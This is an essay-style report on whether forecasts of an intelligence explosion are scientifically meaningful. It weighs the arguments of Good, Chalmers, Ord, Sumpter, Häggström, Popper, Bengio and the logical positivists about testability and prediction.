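# Whether forecasts of an intelligence explosion are scientifically meaningful

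## What a forecast of an intelligence explosion says

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems building better AI systems. People have forecast one since the 1960s, and scientists and philosophers still disagree about whether such forecasts are scientifically meaningful. Some hold that nobody can test them and that science should set them aside. Others reply that science contains many claims about things nobody can observe, and that these are meaningful when they follow from theories that have passed tests. Forecasters have also made different claims, so an objection to one version of the forecast may not apply to another.

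### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

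Good does not say explicitly that the process repeats. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spells out that step. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, whether or not it leads to explosive growth.

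The reasoning yields a sequence of machines, each more intelligent than the last, but it does not show that the steps are large or quick. Scores of 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on, for example, keep rising but never reach 2. Chalmers therefore treats the jump to very high intelligence as a separate premise. He argues that once there are machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, there will soon be machines at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. By "soon" he means within decades, and the premise holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of desire to go on, or a deliberate effort to stop. He does not count everything that might prevent the outcome as a defeater, because that would make the forecast nearly true by definition.

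### Three claims under one name

People sometimes use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI research will speed up greatly because AI does much of it. This report calls that the speed-up claim. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) imagines a simple case in which AI makes progress ten times faster and changes nothing else. The curve of progress keeps its shape, but each calendar year brings the advances that people alone would have made in a decade. Ord thinks even this would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

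The surpassing claim is that AI will come to far surpass people through Good's loop. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later answer to his critics, Chalmers equates an intelligence explosion with a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. His definition does not involve any infinite quantity.

The infinity claim is that some measure of AI capability will reach an infinite value at a particular date.

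None of the three entails either of the others. Research could go ten times faster and then stall before AI reaches the human level. AI could far surpass people while slow experiments and chip factories limited the pace of further research. And a measure can go to infinity without anything very dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes at some task. Its success rate at that task has only risen to 100 per cent, and it may still be hopeless at everything else.

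### How fast is explosive?

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. It need not be fast. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that even one that doubles every two years takes twenty.

In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. A rate that climbs from 2 to 20 per cent and stays there gives only a faster exponential. Ord gives the example of capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern held for ten years, the monthly rate would reach 1,200 per cent, and capability would be enormous but still finite on every date.

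In singular growth, the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The best-known variety is hyperbolic growth, in which the quantity is proportional to one over a power of the time left before that date. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

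A toy example that Ord credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff shows how an infinite amount of growth can fit into a finite time. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of research in one calendar year. The next doubling takes half a year, and the one after that a quarter. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

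| Doublings completed | Time the latest one took | Time elapsed | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 10 | 34 hours | 34 hours short of 4 years | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | about a million times |

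After each doubling, the speed equals four divided by the number of years left until it becomes infinite, which is a simple case of hyperbolic growth. This requires each round of redesign to take half as long as the one before, without end, so the machines would have to redesign and rebuild themselves infinitely many times in the last two minutes.

The researchers in the example get faster but not cleverer. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that a speed explosion amounts to an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

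In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) supposed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two years once a community of artificial researchers matched the human one in size. Money buys artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more of them. His equations reach infinity after 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years, depending on how much people spend. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. He instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years of his middle case.

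One of the earliest models contains an infinity, but its author forecast only a very large speed-up. This is typical. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity will reach infinity in the way the models describe, and Chalmers says that the laws of physics forbid the doublings from going on forever. Showing that infinite intelligence is absurd therefore refutes very few forecasters, and it does not affect the speed-up claim or the surpassing claim.

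### Where the word "singularity" came from

Much of the confusion comes from a second name for the same idea, "singularity". In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's account of the conversation does not include thinking machines, and Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

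Vinge tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. His own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first use of it in print to a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*. In the 1993 essay, he described the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded", and wrote that science-fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

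The word "singularity" has since carried at least three meanings. In mathematics and physics, it is a place where a quantity becomes infinite. For Vinge, it is a horizon beyond which nobody can foresee anything. For von Neumann, as Ulam reports him, it is a turning point in history. The first two meanings are easy to confuse because the theory of black holes has both an infinity and a horizon. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) traces the technological use of the word to black holes and draws on both features. Density and curvature become infinite at the centre, and farther out an event horizon hides everything inside it from outside observers. These features are in different places, and a forecaster can borrow either without the other. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already here, and he also described it as part of one exponential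 with no single tipping point. An exponential never reaches infinity, so he can only have meant a turning point.

### Five ways of being unobservable

Critics often object that nobody can observe an intelligence explosion. People might be unable to observe something for at least five reasons, and some of these weaken a forecast much more than others.

An event may be unobservable only because it has not happened yet. Astronomers can predict an eclipse due in 2090, though nobody can observe it now. All three claims are about the future in this way, which is no more a fault in them than in any other forecast.

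The obstacle to measurement may also be practical. The temperature at the centre of the Earth has a definite value, but no one can lower a thermometer to it. Measurements of AI capability meet such obstacles quite early. The research organisation METR rates AI systems by the length of the computer tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. Its longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR warns against using the present test to estimate anything longer. This makes the surpassing claim hard to test, because AI systems may exceed the range of any test that people can build and check. The speed-up claim compares progress with the pace people would have kept up alone, which nobody can observe once AI does much of the work, except perhaps in a controlled trial. Outsiders also cannot measure how long one turn of the self-improvement loop takes unless the companies disclose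 it, and Ord suggests that governments might require them to. All of these problems also affect the infinity claim, long before its date, though better tests and more disclosure would reduce them.

A barrier that makes observation impossible in principle is more serious. According to general relativity, for example, someone who stays outside a black hole can never receive a signal from inside its event horizon, whatever instruments they have. People alive during an intelligence explosion could still watch what the machines did, because Vinge's wall only limits what people can predict beforehand. Similarly, a chess amateur who cannot work out why a grandmaster made a move can easily see who won. Chalmers stipulates that for his argument intelligence means only what shows in behaviour, and on that reading people could see the results of far superior intelligence. So none of the three claims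 describes something hidden in principle, though a detailed forecast of what superintelligent machines would think or want might come closer.

An infinite value is also unobservable because every instrument has a finite scale. An electrician who measures the resistance of a perfect insulator gets a reading of "over range", the same reading as for a very large but finite resistance. Only the infinity claim has this problem. Sometimes it helps to switch to a measure that gives a finite value. The perfect insulator has a conductance of zero, and Ord's machine with infinite time between mistakes has a success rate of 100 per cent. Even then, a long run without a mistake does not prove that the machine will never make one.

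Finally, the event might leave nobody alive to observe it, as the impact of a large enough asteroid would. None of the three claims includes human extinction. Vinge lists it as one possible outcome of the arrival of superhuman machines, so it fits best as a further forecast added to the surpassing claim. Even if nobody survived to observe the aftermath, people could still observe the event approaching, just as astronomers could track the asteroid for years before it hit.

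### Four different complaints

People who dismiss these forecasts may call them meaningless, untestable, unscientific or improbable, sometimes all in one breath. The words are not interchangeable.

A meaningless claim has no content that could be true or false. The charge of meaninglessness has some force when forecasters talk about "intelligence" as though it came in units. Ord observes that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is or how to assign numbers to it, and that the same progress can be exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. A forecast that intelligence will grow tenfold therefore has no definite content until someone specifies the scale. Eden makes a related complaint that believers in the singularity have disagreed about its causes, its timescale, and whether it is an event or a period. Forecasters can fix both problems by defining their terms, as the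 forecast of a tenfold speed-up in research does.

A claim can have a clear meaning and still be untestable, such as a claim about exactly how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died. Among claims about AI, the claim of growth towards an infinite value is the most open to this problem. According to Ord, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out such growth without strong assumptions about its mathematical form, though they may still count as limited evidence. This result does not apply to the claim of a tenfold speed-up, which is a finite ratio.

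People who call a claim unscientific are objecting to how others arrived at it and how they respond to evidence against it. An astrologer's forecast that a certain man will break his leg on Tuesday is clear and can be checked by Wednesday, but it is still not science. Eden reports that critics have dismissed forecasts of a singularity as speculative, empirically unsound and even pseudo-scientific. These are mostly objections of the same kind, and they can be fair to one forecaster but unfair to another who makes the same forecast on better grounds.

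A claim can also be meaningful, testable and the product of careful work, yet unlikely. Thorstad takes this view of the intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the assumption that very fast growth would last. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the capability of computer chips kept doubling regularly only because the industry put in far more labour and money, while the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. A critic who argues this way has to accept that the forecast is meaningful, because only a meaningful claim can have a low probability, and that facts about the world count for or against it.

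## Two arguments that such forecasts are not science

If either of two arguments is sound, nobody today can make a scientific forecast of an intelligence explosion, however careful they are. The mathematician David Sumpter argued that there are no adequate data for such a forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper, who had quite different forecasts in mind, argued that history depends on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance.

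### A chariot in Mesopotamia

Sumpter (2013) published *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* as a guest post on the blog of Olle Häggström, a fellow mathematician who takes the subject seriously. Sumpter had been reading Luke Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, some articles by Nick Bostrom and work by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He found no logical errors in Muehlhauser's or Bostrom's arguments, but called them "scientifically useless" because they have no connection with anything people have observed.

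Sumpter asks the reader to imagine living in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago and seeing a wheeled chariot for the first time. You predict that another source of power will replace the horses, that tracks will cover the planet, and that chariots will fly and drop bombs that can destroy cities. Your neighbours call this nonsense and tell you to get on with the harvest. So you wonder whether a chariot could carry crops, and you build a four-wheeled waggon. In Sumpter's view, you have advanced science with this, and your neighbours were right to call the forecast of flying chariots nonsense, even though it came true.

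Sumpter argues that scientists build a model, use it to make predictions, test these against data, and revise the model. A forecast of a distant and unprecedented event yields nothing to test, so it cannot be part of this process. In his view, it is also far less probable, given what people have seen so far, than a modest forecast, such as that a person-sized robot will walk for two minutes in a light wind without falling over. He calls a forecast with so little support nonsense. He does not mind people discussing nonsense for fun, as they might watch *The Matrix* or visit a tarot reader, but he wants it kept apart from serious science.

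Sumpter is right that a forecast can come true without the forecaster having had good grounds for it, just as someone can pick the winning lottery number without knowing it beforehand. Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, replied the next day and disputed most of the rest. He was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion is likely and set out only to show that Sumpter's argument fails. He accepted the loop of model and data as a fair description of science but denied that work on intelligence explosions has to fall outside it.

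### What the forecast can rest on

Häggström gave three examples of observations that feed into the forecast: computer hardware had been improving exponentially (Moore's law), the laws of nature have produced intelligent life at least once, and psychologists have found many biases in human reasoning. He wrote that none of these facts implies an intelligence explosion on its own, and that new observations can correct them.

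The existence of human brains shows that physical systems can reach human intelligence, and the biases suggest that there is room above it. Moore's law shows that one ingredient of AI was improving quickly while people did the research. But the forecast depends on what happens once machines do the research, which none of these facts measures. Häggström named this as a key part of the problem. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the return on cognitive investment, meaning whether a gain in intelligence, when applied to further design, leads to a smaller gain or a larger one. If the gains shrink quickly enough, capability levels off. The falling productivity of chip research, which Thorstad cites, is relevant because it measures returns on research, although people did that research.

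Häggström also defended using present data to support claims that nobody can yet test directly. One such claim in 2013 was that an intelligence explosion is likely around 2100. Climate scientists also make such claims about the future, using climate models to derive them from things they can observe, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the way water vapour amplifies warming. He argued that no serious thinker calls these claims unscientific, because science accepts deduction as well as observation. For readers who distrust climate science, he added the claim that a newborn baby immersed from head to toe in fuming nitric acid for 30 minutes will not survive. As far as he knew, nobody had tested this directly, but the evidence for it is overwhelming because it follows from well-established chemistry and physiology.

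These examples refute the rule that every scientific claim needs a direct test of its own. They do not show how well the data support an intelligence explosion, because a deduction supports its conclusion only as strongly as the evidence supports all its premises together. In the acid example, every premise is close to certain. But if an argument needs five premises, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 17 per cent. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the argument gives little reason to believe it. Häggström conceded that climate projections stand on "incomparably firmer ground" than forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and attributed the difference to the youth of intelligence explosion research.

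A commenter named Emil gave another reason to reject the comparison with climate. He argued that the temperatures expected in 2100 are known to be possible, because Sweden already has them at least once a year, whereas nobody has met an intelligence of the kind an explosion would produce. He also compared Moore's law with the growth of population and human life span, which physical limits must eventually stop. Häggström answered that all serious writers on the subject expect growth to level off in the end, but that it is an open problem whether this will happen before or after machines far surpass people.

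### Harder and less probable

Sumpter put his claim about probability in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of data. Write P(M | D) for the probability of a model M given the data D. For two models, the theorem gives:

P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

The left side is the ratio of the two models' probabilities after seeing the data, and the last factor is the same ratio beforehand. The factor between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under M₁ than under M₂. If a model has unknown parameters, statisticians average the likelihood over their possible values and call the resulting ratio a Bayes factor. In Sumpter's story, M₁ is the future with flying bombs and M₂ is the one with four-wheeled waggons. He says the Bayes factor is much lower for M₁, unless one starts with an unacceptable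 prior probability.

It is not clear why the Bayes factor should be low. A Mesopotamian is about as likely to see a chariot roll past whether or not wheeled machines will one day fly, so seeing one is hardly evidence either way. The flying bombs are less probable than the waggon because their prior probability is lower, as many more things have to go right. The two models are also compatible. People who can build aircraft can surely build a four-wheeled waggon, so the more ambitious forecast can never be more probable, and any ambitious forecast will lose this sort of comparison. It would be more useful to ask whether flying machines will ever be built or not. The Mesopotamian had almost no information about that, which justifies great uncertainty but not a tiny probability.

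Häggström objected to the same step, arguing that one task can be many times harder than another without success being many times less likely. His example was the Göteborgsvarvet half marathon, which he had started 16 times and finished every time. He put his chances in the next race at about 99.5 per cent for running the first 500 metres and 97 per cent for the full 21,097.5 metres, though the full distance is a much bigger task.

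Another commenter, Anders M., found this example too easy, because the full race is essentially the same 500 metres repeated 42 times. He suggested rockets instead. A sceptic in 1919 could have argued that because Robert Goddard, the best rocket builder of the day, had trouble making a rocket fly straight for ten metres, a trip to the Moon was extremely improbable. People landed there 50 years later, because each technological advance makes others possible. But Anders M. also said he could not see how anyone in 1919 could have judged whether a Moon landing was very improbable or very likely, which is close to what Sumpter went on to argue.

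If each of the 42 stretches were as risky as the first, Häggström's chance of finishing would be 0.995 to the power of 42, or about 81 per cent. His figure of 97 per cent implies that the later stretches are much safer once he has run the first. Similarly, a technology that needs ten steps has about one chance in a thousand if each step independently has a 50 per cent chance, but a 74 per cent chance if each step has a 97 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. The disagreement is therefore about how probable each step is given the ones before it, and the number of steps settles very little without that estimate. Häggström can base his estimate on 16 finished races, but nobody has a comparable record for intelligence explosions.

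### Models, hypotheses and Darwin

Sumpter replied in the comments that he had not meant to call an intelligence explosion very unlikely, and his original post did say that he did not know whether the idea was true. He now distinguished between a hypothesis, such as that Häggström will finish the race, and a model, by which he meant an understanding of a process that lets someone assign probabilities to hypotheses about it. We have a good model of the race because Häggström and many people like him have run such distances before. Engineers also have a model of walking robots, which they can use to predict roughly how long next year's robot will stay upright, but not whether a robot will one day be completely autonomous.

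Sumpter did not know where to start in modelling an intelligence explosion. He could build a model on developments in bioengineering, on an extrapolation of Moore's law, or on the programs that play the quiz game *Jeopardy!*. Each model would have many parameters that he could not estimate from existing data. He would end up with many plausible models, only some of which predict an intelligence explosion.

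This is a better argument than the one about the chariot, but it leads to a different conclusion. If plausible models disagree and nobody can choose between them, the probability of an intelligence explosion is unknown, and confident dismissals and confident predictions are equally unjustified. Häggström had already noted in a footnote that if the subject is not scientific, neither is the claim that an explosion is very unlikely. Researchers can also work out which parameters make the models disagree and try to measure them.

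Sumpter agreed that hypotheses lie on a spectrum of empirical support, and said he used the word "nonsense" to mark a threshold on it, such as one needed to divide up a limited research budget. Häggström welcomed this as a retreat to a much less extreme position, and noted that climate research already received at least 1,000 times as much money as research on intelligence explosions. Sumpter answered that the probability of a model tends to fall exponentially as data become scarcer, which makes 1,000 a small number, and he continued to call the subject nonsense and, at present, unscientific. But a funding threshold also depends on how much is at stake and on what else the money could buy, and neither affects whether a claim is scientific.

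As a test, Sumpter then suggested that readers look at how much of *On the Origin of Species* discusses data and how much applies theory, and do the same for an article on the intelligence explosion. Charles Darwin had sailed round the world for five years and talked to farmers about how they bred animals before he sketched his tree of life. Sumpter rejected a shortage of data as an excuse, because neurobiology, genetics, studies of behaviour and learning algorithms provide vast amounts of data relevant to intelligence. In his view, the science lies in the many small unanswered questions that those data raise.

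Häggström asked what sort of data Sumpter was demanding. He said that nobody had data proving an explosion possible and likely, but that he had already listed data that could inform a theory. Sumpter replied that he too was asking for data to inform a theory, and that the theorising in the texts Häggström recommended had started before there was enough. In his last comment, Häggström suggested that they both accepted observation and deduction as parts of science but disagreed about the acceptable proportions of each. He would allow more deduction from the same data because the question was so important and he saw no other way to make progress.

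An important question is worth working on, but its importance does not make a long deduction from scanty data more reliable. Sumpter's test is too crude, however, because the amount of data matters less than whether they pin down the quantity on which the conclusion depends. We could learn more about how fast machines would improve other machines from one good series of measurements of research productivity than from a thousand brain scans. Sumpter was also describing the evidence as it stood in 2013, when he thought computer science was in crisis over its lack of progress in machine learning. His objection weakens as relevant data accumulate, whereas Popper's, if sound, will hold as long as knowledge keeps growing.

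### Popper on future knowledge

In another footnote to his reply, Häggström quoted a puzzle from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *The Black Swan*. A Stone Age planner who wants to predict the future has to predict the wheel. But a planner who knows what a wheel looks like already knows how to build one, and so is well on the way to inventing it.

Popper had used a similar thought in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant theories that claim to discover laws or patterns in history and to predict its future course from them. Marx's theory, in which capitalism must break down into socialism, was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

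1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misguided.

McDonough illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population. A forecast of an intelligence explosion looks even more exposed to the argument, because the growth of knowledge is a large part of what it predicts and not just an outside influence. Some readers think that Popper ruled out all such forecasting. The journalist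 Samuel Brittan wrote that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", in a review that Routledge quotes on its page for the book.

The whole argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper argued that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the preface, reports that he later published a proof in *The Open Universe* (1982). Popper described the proof as showing that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

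A predictor may be able to forecast the number of its future results but not their content. For example, a computer that prints the digits of π at a steady rate cannot report the billionth digit before calculating it, but someone can work out in advance when it will reach that digit.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a different objection, that Popper's definition of future knowledge does not show that there will be any, or that it will change much. Popper defines it as what people will know later and do not know now, so it follows trivially that nobody knows any of it now. Similarly, a professor could truthfully tell a class that they won't know the right answers to the exam questions they don't know the right answers to, but this would not show that the exam contains any such questions. The essay grants that there probably will be unforeseen knowledge, since the past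 is full of discoveries nobody anticipated. But this is evidence from experience, and Popper had claimed "strictly logical reasons".

Past experience is fairly persuasive evidence that scientific discoveries are hard to predict. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, recalls that the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan thought it highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Louis Pasteur discovered the protective effect of weakened disease strains after he accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of cholera, and they recovered and later resisted a strong one. He could not have learned to look for this effect from a survey of the field.

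### The winner and the moves

Rescher distinguishes predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery from predicting its content, which Popper's short argument does not do. He sees no inherent problem with the first kind of prediction. The second is difficult because anyone who could describe a discovery in full detail could make it at once. Often a forecaster lacks even the concepts needed to describe it. Aristotle could not have predicted modern genetics because he could not have understood it without learning the science from the ground up. Yet Rescher thinks we can say confidently that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, though we cannot know how.

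The same thing happens in chess. Someone who could foresee every move of a grandmaster could play as well as the grandmaster, so a weak player cannot do it, but can still predict that the grandmaster will beat an amateur. Chess organisations use the Elo rating system to quantify such predictions. In its usual form, a player rated d points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which opening the players will choose.

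The speed-up claim is about the rate of discovery, and the surpassing claim is about whether machines will do better than people at intellectual tasks. Neither requires anyone to describe a discovery in advance, so Popper's argument does not rule them out. It does count against detailed accounts of what superintelligent machines will invent, or of which breakthrough will start an explosion. A reading of Popper broad enough to exclude forecasts of pace would also exclude many sceptical forecasts. For example, the forecast that AI research will slow down because ideas will keep getting harder to find is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge.

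Forecasters of an intelligence explosion are in a worse position than the chess spectator. Elo ratings summarise many past games played under fixed rules, and people can keep checking them against new games. Forecasters have no record of earlier occasions when AI took over AI research. They also lack an agreed way to score the result, because knowledge has no natural unit. Rescher points out that people can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know the extent of the Earth, but cannot estimate how much knowledge remains undiscovered because they have nothing to compare it with. A forecaster therefore has to predict something countable instead, such as the length of the tasks that machines can complete.

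The content of discoveries also affects their pace. An insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, because there are many houses and most fires are unrelated. Forecasters may similarly be able to predict AI's average pace if it advances through many small improvements. But if progress comes from one or two great breakthroughs, its timing depends on what those breakthroughs are, which nobody can foresee. How much Popper's argument weakens forecasts of pace is therefore partly an empirical question about how AI research advances.

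### From discoveries to history

Popper's next step, from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history, also needs care. Mises Wire observes that even if nobody can know the whole course of history, somebody might still know one thing about it, for example that capitalism is doomed. Some outcomes could come about whatever people discover. This point is less helpful to forecasters of an intelligence explosion, because almost every stage of it depends on discoveries.

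More helpfully, Popper himself limited the argument, saying that it leaves room for social theories, such as those of economics, which predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. McDonough's example is a prediction of how much the United States economy will grow in the 12 months after a precisely specified set of tax cuts. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, a blog post from late 2023 by Masrani, an admirer of Popper, applies this limit to two forecasts by Javier Milei, the economist who was about to become president of Argentina. Milei had forecast that if the government lifted its currency controls without a very strong boost to confidence, inflation would reach 150 per cent, or around 450 per cent in a bad case. Masrani accepts this as a prediction because people can check whether the conditions held and what followed. Milei had also forecast a technological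 singularity without giving a date, and Masrani places this among the claims about the future course of history that Popper excluded.

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion are conditional, like the inflation forecast. Good's depends on people first building an ultraintelligent machine, Chalmers's on the absence of defeaters, and Solomonoff's on particular levels of spending. The main trouble with an undated forecast of a singularity is that no amount of waiting can contradict it. This objection concerns falsifiability, and it would apply equally to an undated forecast that had nothing to do with knowledge.

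A published forecast can also change what it describes. McDonough says that Marx's explanation of capitalism's flaws gave capitalists a handbook for preventing the revolution he predicted. A government that believed a forecast of an intelligence explosion might likewise act to stop one. If it succeeded, that would falsify an unconditional forecast but not Chalmers's, which makes an exception for deliberate efforts to stop an explosion.

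Besides making the argument about future knowledge, Popper accused historicists of prophesying from supposed laws of development. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, a blog post of July 2017, Perone accuses futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, the author of *The Singularity Is Near*, of doing the same with exponential growth. Perone objects to futurists presenting their predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves, many of which he thinks came close to what happened.

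This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats an exponential curve as a law. Moore's law, for example, held only because the research effort behind it kept growing, and the curve could bend if that growth stopped. The criticism has less force against a forecaster who calculates the consequences of a proposed mechanism, as Solomonoff did with spending and the cost of computing, because others can examine that mechanism. Perone concludes that the predictions "aren't scientific by any means", but his argument shows only that an exponential curve and a confident author are not enough to make a prediction scientific.

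### Forecasting the pace

Yoshua Bengio (2022), a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, objected in *Superintelligence* to headlines claiming that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter than it by the middle of the century. He wrote that AI researchers did not agree about the future pace of progress and that there was "no scientific basis" for predicting it. He argued that research can stall on one problem for a long time, as physics has on the unification of its forces, or move quickly after a breakthrough, as AI did after deep learning. He advised readers to be warier of such predictions the more exact they seemed. Bengio published the essay on 24 January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

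He was much more confident that people could eventually build AI at least as intelligent as themselves, because the brain is a complex machine. Such AI could become more intelligent than people by having fewer human biases and more data and memory. He was far from certain that it could become wildly more intelligent, because some computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow and nobody yet knows the limits of intelligence.

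Rescher explains why someone can be confident about the general claim but doubtful about the date. A person who estimates that a tree is 25 feet tall can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and completely sure that it is between one inch and 100 yards. Less exact forecasts are generally more likely to be right. By this reasoning, the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence is more likely to be right without a date, though it is also harder to test.

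Bengio based his objection on the irregular progress of research, not on a logical proof like Popper's, so better evidence about what drives that progress could in principle answer it. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that ChatGPT had a "visceral" effect on him, and that he spent the following winter and much of the spring coming to terms with how quickly AI might surpass people. His change of mind about the speed does not by itself supply the scientific basis he had found missing. In September 2026 he co-signed a paper on intelligence explosions.

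## What makes a claim meaningful, testable or scientific

Sumpter called forecasts of an intelligence explosion nonsense, and Masrani denied that an undated forecast of a singularity is a scientific prediction. Their complaints resemble ones that philosophers made in the 1920s and 1930s, when several of them tried to state exactly how a claim must be connected with observation to be meaningful or scientific. The simplest answers failed, but they still help with forecasts because they show how a small change of wording can make an untestable claim testable.

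### The verification criterion

The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who met around the philosopher Moritz Schlick from the early 1920s. They wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics, by which they meant talk of things like the Absolute or the destiny of man. They argued for the verification criterion of meaning, which says that a statement is meaningful only if it is true or false by logic alone or if observation could show whether it is true. The encyclopedia entry *Verifiability Principle* credits Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Circle, with first stating the criterion explicitly in 1930.

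Schlick defended the criterion in an essay that the British philosopher A. J. Ayer later reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959). He imagined someone who claims that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any outward effect. Schlick concluded that the claim is empty, because nothing would be different without the nucleus.

He required only that verification be possible in principle. He wrote that it makes good sense to say there is a mountain 3,000 metres high on the far side of the Moon, even if we knew for certain that nobody would ever get there. Ayer (1952), in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, first published in 1936, used much the same example. No rocket could take him there to look for mountains, but he knew what observations would settle the question. He could not conceive of any observation that would test the philosopher F. H. Bradley's claim that the Absolute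 takes part in evolution and progress. The Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side of the Moon in October 1959, which made Ayer's statement easier to check but did not change its meaning.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion easily pass this test, because we can describe what people would see if machines began to outdo them at research. Even a forecast that nobody would survive to check can pass. Bertrand Russell had objected to the criterion using the statement that atomic war may exterminate life on the planet. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that it is enough if someone can describe the relevant evidence, even if nobody will be there to collect it.

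Ayer also distinguished a strong sense of "verifiable" from a weak one. A statement is verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. He chose the weak sense because "arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of cases, so no finite series of observations can prove it. Some of his allies had accepted that scientific laws were nonsense, though important nonsense, but he thought this was just hedging.

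Rudolf Carnap was a leading member of the Vienna Circle, which had once dismissed the sentence "This stone is now thinking about Vienna" as meaningless. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1937) preferred to admit the sentence into the language of science and call it false. He thought the Circle had mistakenly presented a decision about which language to use as a discovery. A critic who finds an intelligence explosion as absurd as a thinking stone could likewise call the forecast false and give reasons.

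### Popper's criterion

Popper asked a different question, namely when a theory should count as scientific. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1962) recalls that he began asking it in the autumn of 1919. He answered that a theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He relied on a difference between proof and refutation: a million white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Scientists can therefore test a law severely even though they can never prove it.

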